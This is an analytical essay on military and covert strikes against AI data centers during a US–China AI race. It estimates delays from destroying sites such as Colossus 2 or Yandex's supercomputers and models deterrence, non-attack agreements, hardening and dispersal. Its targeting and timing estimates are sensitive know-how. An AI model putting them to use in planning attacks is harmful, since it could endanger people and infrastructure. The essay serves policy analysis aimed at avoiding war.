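Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had left the factories by the end of 2025. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the total would have reached about 48 million by the end of November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. At those shares, the United States would have about 35 million H100-equivalents and China about 4.8 million.

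On these rough figures, Colossus 2 holds about 4 percent of American compute, and destroying it would set the country back about two and a half weeks. Destroying the five largest American sites would set it back about two months. The Chinese sites at Horinger and Zhangbei together hold about 4 percent of China's compute, so losing both would also cause a delay of about two and a half weeks, or nearly six weeks if export controls hold China's compute growth to 1.5-fold a year.

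A longer delay requires a much larger attack. China would have to destroy 38 percent of American compute to slow the United States by six months, about the time Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company needs to catch up. That much compute is equivalent to about nine sites the size of Colossus 2. Only one site that large exists, so China would need to hit dozens of sites.

An attack could set a single company back further. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Anthropic had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle and probably a million or more in total. Losing the campus then would have removed up to half its compute. If Anthropic's compute was growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's was, losing half would have set it back six months.

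A company that lost a data center could rent a replacement. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from a competitor. The attacked company might pay a high price and push out other customers, but the country's AI program would continue.

These averages understate the damage if the decisive work needs one enormous site, because chips scattered among cloud providers could not take over a training run at short notice. The delay would then last until another campus of similar size was available. The United States has several, so an attacker would have to destroy all of them in quick succession. A country with only one would be much more vulnerable.

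### When nobody can replace the chips

The formula gives very long delays when a country cannot buy more chips, because *g* is then close to 1. Yandex seemed to be in this position with its Nvidia A100 chips. Yandex's *Supercomputers* lists 1,592 of them in Chervonenkis, the most powerful of the company's three supercomputers, equivalent to roughly 500 H100s. Chervonenkis supplies about 43 percent of the three machines' combined speed. If the drones had destroyed it and Yandex could increase its computing power by only 20 percent a year, the company would have needed about three years to recover.

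In Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), published on October 15, four specialists said the company's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, so the fans could have drawn in soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards. The article estimated that cleaning could take months and replacing damaged chips years.

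On October 26, in its first public comment on the three supercomputers since the attacks, Yandex said that none was damaged, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex has good reason to sound reassuring, but the outside specialists based their assessment on the cooling system, and Yandex's decision to move the machines fits its account.

The attack still caused a delay. The supercomputers were offline 18 days after the first strike, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Ordinary servers are also hard to replace. People in the Russian industry told Kommersant that buying a significant volume of equipment before the end of 2026 would be nearly impossible, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

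Within eleven days, the best public estimate of the delay to Yandex's AI training fell from possibly years to perhaps a few weeks. An attacker would have the same trouble judging whether a strike had worked and whether to order another.

### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programs to buy time, and analysts still disagree about how much they bought.

| Attack | Low estimate of the delay | High estimate | What survived |
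|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | None, or the attack sped the program up | Several years | Scientists, money and the wish for a bomb |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Little or none | 18 months to two years | Most centrifuges and the ability to make more |
| Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, Iran, 2025 | A few months | Two years or more | Expertise and possibly the enriched uranium |

Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor before it held any fuel. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues that the reactor was badly suited to making bomb material, partly because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi program, finds that it lacked direction before the raid and that Saddam Hussein secretly gave it far more money and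 people afterward. One defector, who was not always reliable, said the program's staff grew from 400 to 7,000. The raid closed one route to a bomb and probably made Iraq try harder on another, though nobody can say how far Iraq would have got with the reactor.

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by making them spin until they broke. American officials privately estimated that the wider sabotage campaign delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Skeptics noted that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising. Their evidence is better because inspectors measured the output, while the officials were judging their own operation.

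After the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, an early American intelligence assessment estimated that the program had been delayed by a few months. The Pentagon said one to two years, and Israeli officials claimed a longer delay. The length of the delay depended heavily on what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could no longer locate. This uranium is the part of a nuclear program most like model weights, because it is small enough to move and most of the enrichment work has already been done. Copying weights is even easier than moving uranium, and it leaves the original in place.

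The formula suggests that equal damage would delay an AI program less, because compute grows much faster than Iran's centrifuge halls did. An attack might also spur less extra effort. Iraq could expand a small program many times over, while spending on AI data centers and chips is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But a government could take chips away from other uses. The five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Washington gave them every AI chip in the country, their compute would rise by about 44 percent or more, enough to make up for an attack that destroyed 30 percent of what they had. A government would find this much easier to order just after a foreign missile had destroyed a campus.

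### Would the attacker know where to strike, and when?

All these estimates assume that the attacker hits the intended target. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a government might wrongly believe a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. It also predicts that better methods and hardware, along with training spread over many sites, will eventually allow progress beyond today's frontier without big data centers.

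Public information identifies about half of the targets. Epoch AI's database covers about 46 percent of the world's compute. If it covers the same share of American compute, an attacker who destroyed every American site in it would delay the country by about eight months. Because that share is uncertain, the delay could be anywhere from four and a half to 20 months. An intelligence service would know of more sites, but it would also need to know which of them mattered. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and interfere with it, a balance few companies could achieve if they tried.

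Judging how close a rival is to success is harder than finding its data centers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and the visible gap between two countries can also be misleading. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have both paused. The gap between their best AI systems stays the same, but both keep accumulating chips, so either could break out faster each month. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, cooperation can last until about month 19, or about month 11 if a country needs two months to put a response into effect. The baseline assumes that compute doubles every six months. At 2.6-fold annual growth it would double in just under nine, so cooperation could probably last longer. A government planning a strike would also need time to be sure, to decide and to move its forces, and its rival would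 keep adding chips in the meantime.

The timing of a strike matters because its effect wears off. Suppose an attack destroys 30 percent of a country's compute and every planned delivery still arrives. The country is at first about four and a half months behind where it would have been, but the gap shrinks to less than seven weeks after one year and about two and a half weeks after two. An attack long before the rival succeeds therefore achieves very little, and one after the rival has finished and copied its model can only limit how many copies run at once. A strike would be most useful in the last few months before success, but a government would have to recognize those months while they were happening.

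## Which policy makes war less likely in an AI race?

A government considering an attack on AI data centers has to weigh the limited delay it would cause against the risk of starting a war. Deterrence by sabotage, non-attack agreements, hardening and dispersal all change this calculation, and one small model is enough to compare them.

### A model of the decision to strike

Suppose one country trails another in AI and fears that the leading country will soon gain a decisive lead, meaning enough power to impose its will on everyone else. The trailing country strikes the other's data centers if

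(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *K*

- *q* is the chance that the leading country gains a decisive lead if nobody interferes.
- *r* is the chance that it still does so after a strike.
- *L* is what the trailing country loses if that happens.
- *K* is what striking costs the trailing country, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war.

The left side is the expected benefit of a strike. The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. A *K* of 20 could stand for a 20 percent risk of a war as bad as losing the race.

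| Situation | *q* | *r* | *L* | *K* | Benefit | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading country is some way from a decisive lead | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 10 | No |
| It is close | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Close, with a non-attack agreement | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 35 | 30 | No |
| Very close, with the same agreement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 35 | 40 | Yes |
| Close, with hardened or dispersed sites | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 10 | No |
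| Close, but the trailing country expects better treatment | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60 | 20 | 18 | No |

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the Perry World House collection, divides the ways to avert a preventive strike into protection, threats and reassurance. In the model, protection raises *r*, a threat to retaliate raises *K*, and reassurance lowers *L*. A non-attack agreement also raises *K*, because a country that breaks it loses something, such as the protection of its own sites. Deterrence by sabotage is meant to change *q* by persuading the leading country not to try for a decisive lead.

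### How strong is the temptation?

Between nuclear powers, the temptation to strike may be much weaker than the table suggests. In the same collection, James Fearon doubts that even a country with superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival, because it would have to destroy every weapon at once in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other methods of attack, such as smuggling in small weapons. He notes that North Korea is quite secure against invasion, despite a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's. A government that accepted this argument might put *q* at 0.1. Even a strike that was certain to work would then bring a benefit of only 10, half its cost.

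Strikes would probably also achieve less than the table assumes. Destroying the five largest American sites would set the United States back by about two months, which would change the outcome only if the race was very close. If such a strike lowered *q* from 0.6 to 0.55, the benefit would be 5. *K* could be far above 20. It would be 50 for a government that considered nuclear war five times as bad as losing the race and put the risk of one at 10 percent.

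But governments act on beliefs that can be wrong. Mueller cites Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. He advises the United States not to oversell what AGI could do militarily, but concedes that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it to investors.

Chinese beliefs are hard to judge from outside. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects China to follow American AI closely and to have good intelligence about it. It also notes that skepticism that today's language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans build superintelligence first and then copy them. In either case, *q* or *L* looks low from Beijing, so a strike has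 little appeal. But an unexpected demonstration could quickly change Chinese leaders' minds.

### What deterrence by sabotage does to the odds

Under MAIM, the leading country knows that its rival is making this calculation, so it stays below the point where the rival would gain from a strike. Suppose a strike would halve the leading country's chance of success. With *L* at 100 and *K* at 20, the trailing country strikes once *q* passes 0.4, so the leading country should stop before then. Nobody attacks, and the race slows. *Against racing to AGI* points out that both sides would slow down, since each can threaten the other.

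Research by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, introduced in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, offers some support for this. They argue that the threat of war can deter a buildup that a rival can see, so preventive wars come mainly from buildups that a rival cannot see clearly. Progress in AI is harder to see than missile silos.

Deterrence also fails if the leading country misjudges its rival. If it thinks *K* is 30 when *K* is really 20, it will believe it is safe until *q* reaches 0.6, but the rival will attack at 0.4. The same thing happens if the two governments agree on *K* but disagree about *q*.

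Suppose a country that carries out covert sabotage loses 20 if the victim identifies it, and the chance of that is one in five. Its expected loss is 4, so sabotage that lowers *q* from 0.3 to 0.25 is worthwhile. On these numbers, a trailing country would start sabotaging long before it considered missiles, and would do so repeatedly. The prisoner's dilemma in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also ends in mutual sabotage. Each operation risks discovery and retaliation. Mueller therefore thinks better methods of tracing attacks are desirable for everyone, because they discourage sabotage without threatening anybody.

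*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates a world of sabotage threats as having a high risk of war and a medium risk of losing control of AI. It rates both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt and high under an American race for dominance. These ratings are judgments by researchers at MIRI, who favor a halt. But the rating for sabotage fits the model, in which the threat slows the race and keeps both countries constantly ready to attack.

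### Why promises are weakest near the finish

A non-attack agreement avoids that constant readiness, but it depends on a promise, and the theory of war gives a reason to distrust promises when the balance of power is about to change. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asks why countries fight when they could divide whatever they might win and avoid the damage. Sometimes they fight because one misjudges the other, but they may also fight when they understand each other perfectly, because no court can hold a country to a deal after it has grown strong enough to ignore it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

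Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when it leads to war. Two countries dispute a territory, and fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of its value. One country is rising, and its chance of winning a war will soon go up by Δ. The other can fight now or accept a deal that the rising country will later rewrite in its own favor. If both care enough about the future, the declining country fights when

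Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a rise in probability of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war. If it would destroy a third, the rise has to exceed 50 points. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points.

That is reassuring about an all-out nuclear war, but less so about a limited strike or a hidden cyberattack, which a government might hope would have few consequences for it. On the other hand, a war in Powell's model settles the contest permanently, while a strike on a data center campus only postpones it. The leading country would rebuild, and its rival would face the same decision a year later against an angrier opponent.

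In an AI race, both countries would like the leader to make a credible promise not to abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts Fearon's and Powell's models to a race led by the United States. It assumes that the leading country is either restrained or aggressive, and that only its own government knows which. The trailing country must decide, before it finds out, whether to attack.

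Patell and Guest look for a signal that only a restrained country would send. Spending money in advance doesn't work, because an aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding an attack and would spend the money too. A public promise works only if the country would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by dominating everyone else, and a dominant country would have little reason to worry about its reputation. Governments also change, so even an honest promise might not bind the next president.

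They are more hopeful if the trailing country is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States is on course for one, or whether it would use one aggressively. Reassurance then only has to lower the benefit of a strike below its cost, as in the last row of the table, where *L* falls from 100 to 60.

### Would repeated dealings help?

Countries that expect to deal with each other for years can punish a broken promise later. Suppose a non-attack agreement is worth 3 points a year to the trailing country and has an 80 percent chance each year of keeping that value for another year. Its expected total value is 3 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 15, which is the amount it adds to *K* in the table.

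Suppose the trailing country starts to think its rival may soon be strong enough to ignore every agreement. The yearly chance falls to 40 percent, and the value of the agreement falls to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 5. *K* drops from 35 to 25. If *q* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.4, the benefit of a strike is 30, so the trailing country launches an attack that the agreement would previously have prevented.

The agreement is therefore least useful when the temptation to break it is greatest. The Russian and Ukrainian energy truces, which worked somewhat in spring and collapsed before winter, fit this pattern. Repeated dealings help more if nobody can tell when the race is about to end, or if the trailing country expects to catch up within a few years. Patell and Guest note that in the second case a promise only has to last until that country catches up.

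### Would smaller deals help?

Powell also describes a model by Fearon in which countries bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger, such as high ground. Even when one concession leads to another, the countries never fight if each concession shifts power only slightly, but war breaks out if a single concession shifts it a lot. In Powell's version, with a fifth of the value at risk, the shift has to be at least 25 points to cause a war.

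The United States and China could copy this by raising the permitted size of training runs in small steps, with inspections before each increase, so that neither had to stake its survival on a single promise. The leading country could also share the benefits of its AI in installments. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behavior. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets that the leading country forfeits if it breaks its word.

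Small steps would fail if AI progress came in a jump. In an intelligence recursion, limits would be out of date by the time inspectors checked compliance. Escrow has a similar weakness, because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times over.

### Would fear of losing control help?

Both governments might hold back if they thought superintelligence could escape human control. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather stop if the other does, and races only because it fears the other won't. Verification could remove that fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries that can race or pause, and finds cost thresholds above which pausing is in each country's own interest. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result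 in a RAND model, where cooperation becomes stable once the expected cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees. He argues that a catastrophe that hits everyone drops out of each country's calculation. Suppose the first country to deploy superintelligence wins a prize of 50, but there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that costs every country 1,000. A country that expects its rival to deploy anyway compares two bad outcomes:

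- If it waits, it expects −300.
- If it deploys first, it expects 0.7 × 50 − 300 = −265.

So it deploys, and it would still deploy if the disaster were twice as bad, when the figures would be −600 and −565. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which countries knowingly do this, and expects that smaller accidents along the way would not stop the race either.

These models conflict less than they seem to. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the other side will not stop, while Abraham and colleagues study the choice before the race starts. If the rival would also wait, waiting is worth 0 and not waiting is worth −265. Fear of losing control can therefore support an agreement if each government can check that the other has stopped, but it does little if neither can. Tan's remedies include sharing the prize, which would reduce the reason to go first.

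Fear can also make a strike more likely. If the trailing country thinks its rival will lose control of its AI, its own loss *L* rises, say from 100 to 150. With *q* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.15, the benefit of striking goes from 15 to 22.5, which is now more than *K*. Both countries therefore have to share the fear for it to make war less likely, because a strike is more likely when only the trailing country is afraid than when neither is.

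### The danger while the concrete is drying

Hardening data centers doesn't depend on trust between rivals. Once the work is finished, a strike achieves little, and in the table this is enough to prevent one. But hardening takes time, and a rival can watch it happen.

Suppose the trailing country doesn't yet know how the race will go. Next year it will learn that the other side's chance of a decisive lead is either 0.8 or 0.1, and the two are equally likely. Its expected losses are:

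| What it does | Expected loss | If the other side is hardening its sites |
|---|---|---|
| Never strikes | 45 | 45 |
| Strikes today, leaving a chance of 0.2 | 40 | 40 |
| Waits, and strikes next year only if the news is bad | 30 | 45 |

Without hardening, the country does best to wait and see what happens, because a strike next year would still cut the chance from 0.8 to 0.3. If the sites will be hard enough by next year that a strike would only cut the chance to 0.7, a strike at that point will no longer be worthwhile, so waiting means never striking. In that case attacking today is the best choice, and hardening has replaced a 50 percent chance of war next year with a war now.

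A country can avoid this problem by building protection early. While *q* is below 0.2, even a perfect strike is worth less than 20, so the rival has no reason to rush an attack. Protection against drones and arson should be fairly safe at any stage, because it hardly changes *r* for a country with ballistic missiles. The most dangerous form of protection is deep shelters built late in a close race.

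### One-sided hardening and the 1972 missile treaty

A country that hardens its own sites also has less to fear from retaliation, which may make it bolder. Suppose its *K* is 20, and 8 of those points are the data centers it expects to lose if it attacks another country. Hardening lowers *K* to 12. If *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.15, the benefit of striking a rival is 15, which is less than *K* before hardening but more than *K* after it. The bolder country could be the one in the lead. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers the possibility that a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself as well as to deny them to a rival.

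American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem with missile defenses. If each side has 1,000 warheads and one builds a shield that can stop 100, the shield is nearly useless against a full attack. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the enemy's warheads, the shield can stop the 100 that remain. A modest defense is therefore most useful to the side that attacks first, and the other side knows this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a later protocol reduced this to one site.

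The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Fearon writes that Russian worries about this withdrawal and American missile defense appear to have contributed to new Russian weapons that a missile shield can't stop. One is Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. A country that can no longer reach its rival's data centers might likewise look for something else to threaten.

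The comparison is limited because a missile shield protects a whole population, while a bunker protects chips. A country with perfectly safe data centers would still have cities to lose, so most of *K* would remain. Mueller also points out that measures to protect AI sites, unlike most military spending, add little to a country's ability to attack others.

Hardening on both sides is safer than hardening on one. If the rival in the example also protects its sites and *r* rises to 0.25, the benefit of attacking it falls from 15 to 5, below 12. Both sides therefore have a reason to agree on how much protection each may build, and to build it at about the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather have both sides stay exposed, as under the 1972 treaty. The two positions can't be fully reconciled because, as Mueller writes, a country cannot "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability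 to reassure".

### Dispersal and the advantage of striking first

Dispersing data centers raises *r* just as hardening them does, but a rival is less likely to see dispersal as fortification, since companies also spread out to find electricity. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is already hard to attack effectively because of its size and variety, though he expects companies to resist paying for more resilience than they think they need.

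Dispersing data centers helps most in a crisis. Powell shows that an advantage in striking first can cause war through the same commitment problem, because a country that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first and gain better odds. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, peace breaks down when a country's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck. Four years before the Gulf attacks, Clarke and Whittlestone warned in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) that vulnerable data centers could make war more tempting, and that armies might feel pressure to use powerful AI systems before losing them. Spreading military computing over many sites reduces both dangers. Dispersing a campus that only trains models does less, because its loss would not affect the fighting for months.

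Spreading data centers across many sites makes it harder for rivals to judge who is ahead. This is a serious problem under MAIM, because a country can't deter a project it can't see. Rivals could still see and count large sites if there were more of them, but a country could hide a program more easily among many sites than at one.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, mainly advise the United States to become resilient enough to survive the transition to AGI however it goes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This avoids the worst risks of sabotage threats, but the race still determines *q*.

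### Combining the policies

An agreement and protection work better together than either alone. In the fourth row of the first table, the agreement fails at *q* = 0.9. If hardening and dispersal had already raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.7, the benefit of striking would be 20. That is less than the 35 that a healthy agreement provides, and less than the 25 that would apply if most of the agreement's value had gone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends a similar mix of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

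For the next few years, while neither government seems convinced that the other is about to win, a pledge to spare data centers, backed by dispersed sites, looks better than relying on threats of sabotage. Physical strikes already look like a poor choice, and this policy would make them a worse one without keeping anyone's forces on alert.

Protecting data centers doesn't remove the trailing country's reason to act, which is a large gap in the policy. In this last example the country doesn't strike, but it still expects a 90 percent chance of disaster, so it would look for other means, such as covert sabotage or a threat somewhere else. Only a policy that lowers *q* or *L* removes its reason for doing so. Threats of sabotage may lower *q*, but they raise the risk of war. A verified agreement to slow down would lower *q* more safely, but two governments that trusted inspections enough to sign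 one would already have solved most of the problem.

| Policy | Crisis stability | Race stability | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | Poor: both sides stay ready to attack, and accidents look like sabotage | Good if both believe the threat, since both slow down | Visible projects, well-understood limits, and sites that stay easy to damage |
| Non-attack agreement | Good until one side seems about to win | Mixed: it calms fears of attack but doesn't slow anyone down | Something to lose on both sides, inspections, and a future in which the agreement still matters |
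| Hardening | Good once finished on both sides; poor during late or one-sided construction | Mixed: rivals may seek heavier weapons or build shelters of their own | An early start and similar protection on both sides |
| Dispersal | Good: there is less to gain from striking first | Mixed: progress is harder to see and harder to stop | Spare capacity, fast links between sites, and sites that rivals can still count |
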